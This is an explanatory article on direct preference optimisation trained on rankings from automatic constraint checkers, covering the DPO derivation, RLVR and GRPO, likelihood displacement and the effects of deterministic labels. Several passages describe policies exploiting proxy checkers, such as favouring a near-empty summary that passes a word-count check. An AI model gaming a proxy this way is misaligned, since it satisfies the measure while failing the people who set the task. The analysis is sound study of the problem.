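# Direct preference optimisation with automatic constraint checks as the training signal

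## What are preference training and automatic constraint checking?

Preference training adjusts a generative model, such as a language model, using comparisons between outputs. A judge marks which of two outputs for the same request is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce that output and less likely to produce the other. The judge is usually a person, but a computer program can do the job when the request contains requirements that a program can test, such as a length limit, a word that must appear or a plan that must reach its goal. Automatic constraint checking means running such a program on each output. The two ideas are easy to combine because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method, DPO, that needs only ranked pairs and works the same way whether a person or a program ranked them.

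### How a language model assigns a probability to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, or what Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe as a distribution over the vocabulary. To write a text, the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

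$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y is the output, y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} stands for all the tokens before it. A three-token output whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. Longer outputs have absurdly small ones: at 0.5 per token, a text of 65 tokens comes out at less than one in ten billion billion. The absolute number is thus of little use. Training methods take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and they look at ratios, that is, how much more probable an output has become than it was before training. Seen in this way, as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, the model in training is a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

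A model that has only been pre-trained on large amounts of text just continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with questions about other capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. Training lowers the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the example answer. This is the same loss as in pre-training, except that it excludes the prompt tokens.

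Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write good answers, and it only shows the model what to imitate. The lack of negative examples matters when a request sets a constraint, such as a 50-word limit. A 50-word summary and a 51-word summary may share almost every token, so raising the probability of the first will tend to raise the probability of the second too, even though the second breaks the limit. Preference training works on whole responses and, as Lambert points out, also shows the model what to avoid.

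Rankings are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note. An editor who would need fifteen minutes to write a good short summary can read two and pick the better one in a minute, and she can often recognise a summary better than any she would have written herself. However, a ranking carries very little information, because it records only which summary she preferred and not by how much or why.

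### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way of using rankings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Next, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to produce outputs with high scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this method, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

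To get from choices to scores, the second stage needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose two summaries have scores of 2 and 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the probability that the judge prefers the first summary is 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The reward model's loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, that loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first summary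 and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. The loss is higher when the model orders the pair incorrectly, so training to reduce it corrects these mistakes.

The formula treats preferences as noisy, so the weaker output sometimes wins. Lambert calls it a useful approximation of human preferences. It is a less natural description of a program that always gives the same result for the same pair.

In the third stage the policy samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

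$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty for drift. π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from which training started, and the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

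The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the rewards are 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A policy that changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises its average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If β is 0.1, the penalty is under 0.04, so the change is worthwhile. If β is 2, the penalty is about 0.74, which is more than the gain, so the policy does better to keep the original probabilities.

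Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, so its scores become meaningless if the policy's outputs move too far from them. Second, without the penalty, the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The standard algorithm for this stage, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples text throughout training and also trains a *value model*, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. DPO aims at the same objective but trains the policy on the preference pairs directly with a classification loss, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

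### What a checker can and cannot test

Suppose a newspaper editor asks a language model to summarise a long article about the closure of a hospital. The summary may have at most 50 words and must name the two people at the centre of the story, Maria Okafor and Daniel Reyes. A few lines of code can test both requirements: split the text at the spaces, count the pieces, and search for the two names. That code is a *checker*, meaning any automatic procedure that tests an output against stated constraints. What it returns (pass or fail, a count of violations or a graded score) is the *constraint-violation signal*. Four possible summaries might fare like this:

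| Summary | Words | Both names? | Checker | Accurate and useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Gives the decision, who took it and why | 46 | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| B. The same text with the two names swapped | 46 | Yes | Pass | No: it blames the wrong person |
| C. Accurate and clear, with one clause too many | 53 | Yes | Fail | Yes |
| D. "Maria Okafor and Daniel Reyes disagree about a hospital." | 9 | Yes | Pass | Hardly |

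Swapping the names makes a true summary false but changes nothing that the program counts. To catch the error, a reader or a second model, which can make errors of its own, has to compare the summary with the article. Comparing C with D is more awkward because most editors would choose C and cut three words, but the checker ranks D higher. A training pair based on that ranking would push the policy towards D.

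Checkers exist for many other kinds of output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic algebra and proof assistants for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses for games. It also argues that a deterministic check removes the errors of a learned reward model, so the only remaining failure is an incorrect output that passes the check. Summaries B and D suggest that this failure covers many cases.

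Checkers can also make mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat them as noisy, with both false positives (wrong answers accepted) and false negatives (right answers rejected). The summary checker produces false negatives too. For example, if it searches for the full string "Maria Okafor", it will reject a summary that introduces her as "hospital director Okafor", which any editor would accept. Better code can fix that kind of mistake. With Summary B, however, the code worked as its author intended but wasn't written to test accuracy.

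A checker's author must also decide what form the signal takes. A *hard constraint* is either satisfied or not, so under a 50-word limit, summaries of 51 and 500 words both fail. A graded score keeps more information. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines a check that can return any whole number from 0 to K. The editor's request can be scored this way with K = 3, giving one point for the length and one for each name. Summary C then scores 2, and an overlong text with neither name scores 0. *Chart Specification* (2026) takes grading further. Its model writes code to redraw a chart from a picture, and the reward measures how closely the new chart's structure matches the original's, whereas a simpler check would only test whether the code ran.

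Graded scores require someone to decide whether a missing name is worse than 20 extra words, and the chosen weights affect the training. Finer scores also give a policy more to exploit, and Cai and colleagues report that many systems reduce the signal to 0 or 1 for this reason.

Whichever form it takes, the signal is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the real aim. The editor wants a summary that tells a hurried reader what happened, and the part of that aim that code can check is "at most 50 words, both names present". If the page layout cuts off everything after the fiftieth word, the proxy matches the aim on length, but only on length. Lambert stresses that reward models are proxies too. When a proxy differs from its aim, further training can raise the measured score while true quality stalls or falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

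### Reinforcement learning on the checker's result

A checker can also replace the reward model in reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced this under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the learned score with a function that gives a fixed reward (10 in Tulu 3's runs) if the output passes and 0 otherwise. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, some from school and competition mathematics and some that combined ordinary instructions with constraints much like the editor's. Each constraint template had its own verification function. Training used PPO and started from a model already trained with DPO. For the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.4% on a benchmark of checkable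 instructions and from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

Most later RLVR systems replace PPO with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops the value model. For each prompt, it samples a group of outputs (64 in the original experiments), scores them all, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each output. If four summaries are sampled and one passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The passing summary gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, the differences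 from the average and the standard deviation are all zero. The advantage is then 0/0, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) observes, and the group provides no ranking to learn from. GRPO does not depend on a checker, since the original experiments scored outputs with a trained reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores new outputs from the policy as it changes, whereas basic DPO learns from preference pairs prepared beforehand.

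### What "constraint" refers to

Papers in this field use "constraint" for several largely unrelated things. Rafailov and colleagues call the KL term a constraint, although in their objective it is a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. It applies to the policy's whole distribution, not to the content of any single output. If the reference model always wrote 80 words, a policy that matched it exactly would incur no KL penalty but would break the editor's limit every time.

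The editor's limit is a rule that each output must satisfy, which is the kind of constraint a checker tests. Checking whether a summary obeys it requires no knowledge of the model that wrote it.

In constrained reinforcement learning, a constraint is a cap on expected cost. The designer maximises the average reward on condition that the average of some cost c stays below a budget d:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

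Let c be 1 for a summary of more than 50 words and 0 otherwise, and let d be 0.05. A policy meets the cap if, on average, at most one summary in twenty is too long, so the editor may still receive an overlong summary. Standard DPO on pairs ranked by a checker makes rule-breaking outputs less probable relative to the outputs they were paired with, but it does not cap how often they occur.

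## How does direct preference optimisation learn from ranked pairs?

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution that expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. They can then apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself, so they do not need to train a separate reward model.

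### From the objective to the loss

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, just as the expected reward is, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

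The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is the denominator, because the reference probabilities no longer sum to 1 once the factor e^(r/β) has reweighted them. Dividing them by their total,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

gives a proper distribution, π\*, and the objective becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Changing the policy does not change Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\* itself:

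$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Reinforcement learning has to search for this policy by sampling outputs and adjusting the policy. The formula gives it directly, by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescaling. In the earlier example, the two outputs have reference probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 2, the factor for the first output is e^0.5, about 1.65, and the best policy gives the two outputs probabilities of 0.622 and 0.378. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the first output gets practically all the probability.

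For real text nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible output. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^325 different texts of 65 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

One can now read any policy as the best response to some reward function, namely the one that scores an output by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

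$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_c is the chosen output and y_r is the rejected one. The two-output example confirms the cancellation. With β = 2, the expression inside the brackets is 2 × ln(0.622/0.5) − 2 × ln(0.378/0.5), which comes to 1, the original difference in reward.

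The last step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π\* and asks it to make the rankings in the data as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

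Direct preference optimisation uses the loss of an ordinary reward model, but replaces the learned score with an *implicit reward*, which is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The loss for a pair requires only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, all computed from existing text.

### What one update does

Training moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single pair, that direction is

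$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\, \sigma(-m)\,[\,g_c - g_r\,]$$

Here m is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. The gradients g_c and g_r are the directions in weight space that most quickly increase the log-probability of the chosen and rejected outputs, respectively.

The term in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected output. The σ term in front scales the update by the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the rejected output is the better one. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly therefore gets a larger update than one it already ranks correctly.

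Suppose that β is 0.1 and a pair has these log-probabilities:

| Output | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −43 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.57, the loss is −ln(0.57), or about 0.55, and the weight is σ(−0.3), or about 0.43. Multiplying the weight by β gives a push of 0.043 times the bracket. How far the log-probabilities move depends on the learning rate and the network. If the step takes them to −37.5 and −43.5, the margin grows to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.51 and the weight falls to 0.40, so the next push on this pair is slightly weaker.

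At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. If the policy had instead moved the wrong way, to −45 for the chosen output and −37 for the rejected one, the margin would be −1 and the weight 0.73. At a margin of 5 the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 models on 1,000 pairs for 1,000 passes and added up the weight each pair received. The tenth of pairs with the most weight accounted for about 11% of the total at first and 40 to 44% at the end.

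The weight is necessary. Rafailov and colleagues tried "unlikelihood" training, which raises the log-probability of chosen outputs and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote long strings of the word "when". A log-probability can be lowered without limit, but DPO's shrinking weight gradually reduces the push to lower it.

The margin can be positive even when the policy is more likely to write the rejected output than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model had given the chosen output a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −42, and the policy gives them −48 and −43. The changes are the same as in the table, so the margin and the loss are too, but the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected output.

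### The training loop and the role of β

In code, DPO is hardly longer than supervised fine-tuning:

```
# once, before training
for each pair (x, chosen, rejected):
    ref_gap = logp_ref(chosen | x) - logp_ref(rejected | x)

# training
for each batch of pairs:
    gap    = logp_policy(chosen | x) - logp_policy(rejected | x)
    margin = beta * (gap - ref_gap)
    loss   = average of -log(sigmoid(margin))
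    update the policy's parameters to lower the loss
```

Each `logp` is the sum of the log-probabilities of the output's tokens. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert recommends computing the reference model's values in advance, as above, because that cuts peak memory by about half. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth, but they raised β to 0.5 for summarisation.

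In the formula for the best policy, a smaller β makes e^(r/β) vary more sharply with the reward r. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a 2025 monograph, the policy then concentrates on high-reward outputs, moves further from the reference model and loses diversity, with a greater risk of unstable training. A larger β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

With a smaller β, the model needs a larger shift in log-probability to reach the same margin. Suppose judges prefer the chosen output 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The loss for such pairs is lowest at a margin of 1, which takes a relative shift of 1/β in log-probability. With β = 0.5 the shift is 2, so the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of about 7. With β = 0.1 the shift is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. In the worked pair,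 raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would lift the margin from 0.3 to 1.5 for the same shift, and the larger margin would cut the weight from 0.43 to 0.18.

However, DPO does not measure the KL divergence during training. PPO compares the policy with the reference model on text that the policy has just generated, whereas DPO compares them only on the two outputs in each pair. The penalty on drift holds for the solution described in the derivation, but training on a finite set of pairs may not reach that solution.

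### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows that writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) does not restrict which preferences or best policies can be represented. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, as when every output for one prompt gains 100 points. Equivalent reward functions produce the same preference probabilities and the same best policy, so rankings cannot be used to distinguish them. The theorem states that every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, and a further proposition states that it contains only one. For the two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 2, the equivalent reward function of this form gives 0.44 and −0.56, which still differ by 1.

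The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every possible output a probability above zero. Language models normally meet the second condition because they give every token some probability. The condition "for some policy" is harder to meet, because the policy can be any probability distribution, whereas a network can represent only those that its weights allow. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats the policy as a function of a finite list of weights and argues that DPO is then a misspecified estimator, meaning that the model being fitted may not include the truth. Theorem 1 also doesn't establish whether training on a limited number of pairs will find the right policy, even if the network could represent it.

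### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue a film review in a positive tone from an opening of 2 to 8 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked all six possible pairs per opening with an automatic sentiment classifier, which produced 150,000 pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO obtained the most reward at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, although both methods aim at the same objective. The classifier that ranked the training pairs also scored the results, so the experiment measures how efficiently DPO optimises a given signal, not the quality of the reviews.

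The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J trained on people's rankings of summaries. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. With the least random sampling, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. More random sampling made PPO much worse but affected DPO less. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. That is a modest lead, given that two people judging the same pair agreed in only 65% of cases. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

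The evidence from the third task, single-turn dialogue, is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of 170,000 conversations and found that DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred answers. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. They had no good PPO model to compare with, since the public one they tried did no better than the base model. GPT-4, which judged the answers, also made mistakes. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the dataset's preferred answer was 11, and GPT-4 chose it as accurate over a rambling DPO answer that began with the correct sum.

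Lambert recalls that people took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Developers still used it in late 2025, for example in the open language model Olmo 3, though Lambert regards it as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected outputs' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, so it can stay the same while both outputs become less probable. If both of the policy's log-probabilities in the worked example were 10 lower, at −48 for the chosen output and −53 for the rejected one, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss 0.55, but the chosen output would be about 3,000 times less probable than under the reference model.

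In practice, the average log-probability of the chosen outputs can fall even as the loss goes down. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this *likelihood displacement*. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever probability the two outputs lose between them goes to outputs outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those outputs are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, so it isn't confined to the training pairs.

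The gradient pushes the chosen output up, so it may seem odd that its probability falls at all. The reason is that both outputs depend on the same weights. In the notation of the update rule above, a small update on a single pair moves the weights along g_c − g_r, and the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

$$g_c \cdot (g_c - g_r) = \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

which is negative when the rejected output's gradient overlaps enough with the chosen one's. Take a network with two weights, g_c = (1, 1) and g_r = (2, 1). The update direction is (−1, 0), so the chosen log-probability falls by one unit and the rejected one by two. The margin has grown, as the loss requires.

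Razin and colleagues tested how little it takes. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with answers of one token each. The probability of the chosen answer dropped by at least 0.21 in every run, and some of the answers that gained meant the opposite:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Notable answers that gained |
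|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Their explanation is based on the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the negative meaning they share. The resulting vector may point towards "Yes".

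For longer outputs they derived a score called *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES). It has the same form as the expression above with the sign reversed, but replaces the gradients with the vectors that the network computes while reading the two outputs. They sorted the pairs of UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had ranked, by this score and trained separately on five subsets of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the further the probability of the chosen outputs fell, and on the pairs with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, so pairs that look alike to a reader do not necessarily cause it.

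*From r to Q* (2024) suggests another cause, which arises from the common practice of first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen outputs. Those outputs then resemble samples from the reference model, and the average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is the negative of a KL divergence. This average can't be positive, so the chosen outputs must on average lose probability as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. This can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

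*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect". After the two outputs of a pair diverge, there are points in the rejected text where training only pushes a token's probability down. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 at such a point, and training pushes down the last. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind these probabilities changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains probability, while the two middle tokens lose it even though training did not target them. Over many steps, probability concentrates on the policy's single most likely output, and other outputs, including the chosen ones, keep becoming less likely.

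*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause of falling output probabilities to the objective. The paper proves that the DPO loss also follows from a second optimisation problem, in which the drift penalty counts only the outputs in the dataset, usually two per prompt. If some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for this second problem gives both outputs in the pair at most 1/e (about 37%) of their reference probability. The proof applies to ideal solutions, not to the course of training. In the paper's experiment, which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes through the data), 99.63% of the chosen outputs that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the other three.

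The harm from displacement depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models at that task. It is riskier in mathematics because only a few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematical reasoning worse.

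Razin and colleagues found that DPO training meant to make models safer made them refuse fewer unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request, marked refusals as better than compliance and trained on the pairs. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the policy was trained to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores led to higher refusal rates than adding the loss did.

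## What changes when a checker supplies the rankings?

Replacing the annotators with a program does not require changing the DPO training code, but it makes the labels deterministic. In the usual formal set-up, described in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, each label is a random draw from a preference distribution, so a second annotator might have ranked the same two outputs the other way. A word counter that ranks a 46-word summary above a 53-word one will do so every time.

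If a checker always ranks one output above another, the Bradley-Terry formula can't match that ranking with a finite difference in reward, because σ of any finite difference is below 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the fitted reward gap is then infinite, and that β no longer limits how far the best policy moves from the reference model.

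### An infinite reward gap

Let p be the probability that the judge prefers output y_c to output y_r. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a formula for the ideal DPO policy that holds for any p:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

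The policy starts from the reference model's odds and multiplies them by the judge's odds, raised to the power 1/β.

Suppose a model can produce only two outputs, a valid one with reference probability 0.2 and an invalid one with 0.8, so the odds are 0.25. With a reward of 1 for the valid output, 0 for the invalid one and β = 0.5, the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds by e², about 7.39, and its optimum puts about 0.65 on the valid output. DPO has the same optimum if the judge prefers the valid output 73% of the time, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward difference of 1. More consistent judges give these optima:

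| How often the judge prefers the valid output | Probability of valid, β = 0.5 | Probability of valid, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 99% | over 0.999 | 0.39 |
| 99.9% | over 0.999 | 0.50 |
| always | 1 | 1 |

Raising β tenfold makes a large difference in the first row and none in the last.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the fact that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, so near-certain wins get too much weight. In one of their examples, DPO settled on an output that beat a single rival 99% of the time, although another output beat each rival 75% of the time.

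They also trained small policies over three outputs, with each pair compared once and the results forming a consistent order. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top output at every value of the KL setting they tried. DPO also pushes the probability of an output that never wins to zero. These policies had only three adjustable numbers each, so the runs confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how quickly a language model would reach the same result.

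Human labels can have the same problem. If annotators prefer an output 80% of the time and the dataset holds one label per pair, each label still records only a win or a loss. Even with three labels per pair, all three favour the better output in about half the cases (0.8³ = 0.51). In practice, conflicting human labels on similar pairs probably hold the network back, because it has to compromise between them. A length check never supplies conflicting pairs. A checker's mistakes don't create conflicts either, because they are consistent, so code that rejects "hospital director Okafor" will reject that phrase in every pair.

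A policy that almost always produces valid summaries suits an editor with a strict 50-word limit, but the checker doesn't test whether those summaries are accurate. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of all the thousands of valid texts by the same factor, so accurate summaries stay as common among the valid ones as they were before. Training on pairs that a valid output always wins leaves those proportions undetermined, because the loss approaches zero whichever valid outputs become most likely. Whether the policy favours Summary A, which is accurate, or Summary D, which contains almost no information, then depends on the course of training.

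### What early stopping does

No training run reaches infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to curb this kind of overfitting, and with always-win labels it takes over much of the work that the KL penalty was supposed to do. To see how, let gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 adjust just one number, the log-odds of the valid output:

| Steps | Probability of valid, β = 0.5 | Probability of valid, β = 5 |
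|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.9999 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | over 0.9999 | 0.75 |

So β still affects how fast the policy moves, but not where it ends up. Late in training, each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3/β to the log-odds. Readers therefore can't tell from β alone how far the policy moved. They also need the amount of training or, better, a measured KL divergence.

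Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise a more general version of this problem in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that the constraints developers inevitably place on optimisation can obscure the link between DPO and RLHF with an optimal reward, and they give a new derivation of DPO, from Gaussian estimation, that is meant to hold under such constraints. The problem also arises with human labels, but it is more serious with a checker, because the DPO loss then reaches its optimum only at infinity, and a policy whose training is stopped before then is not at the optimum.

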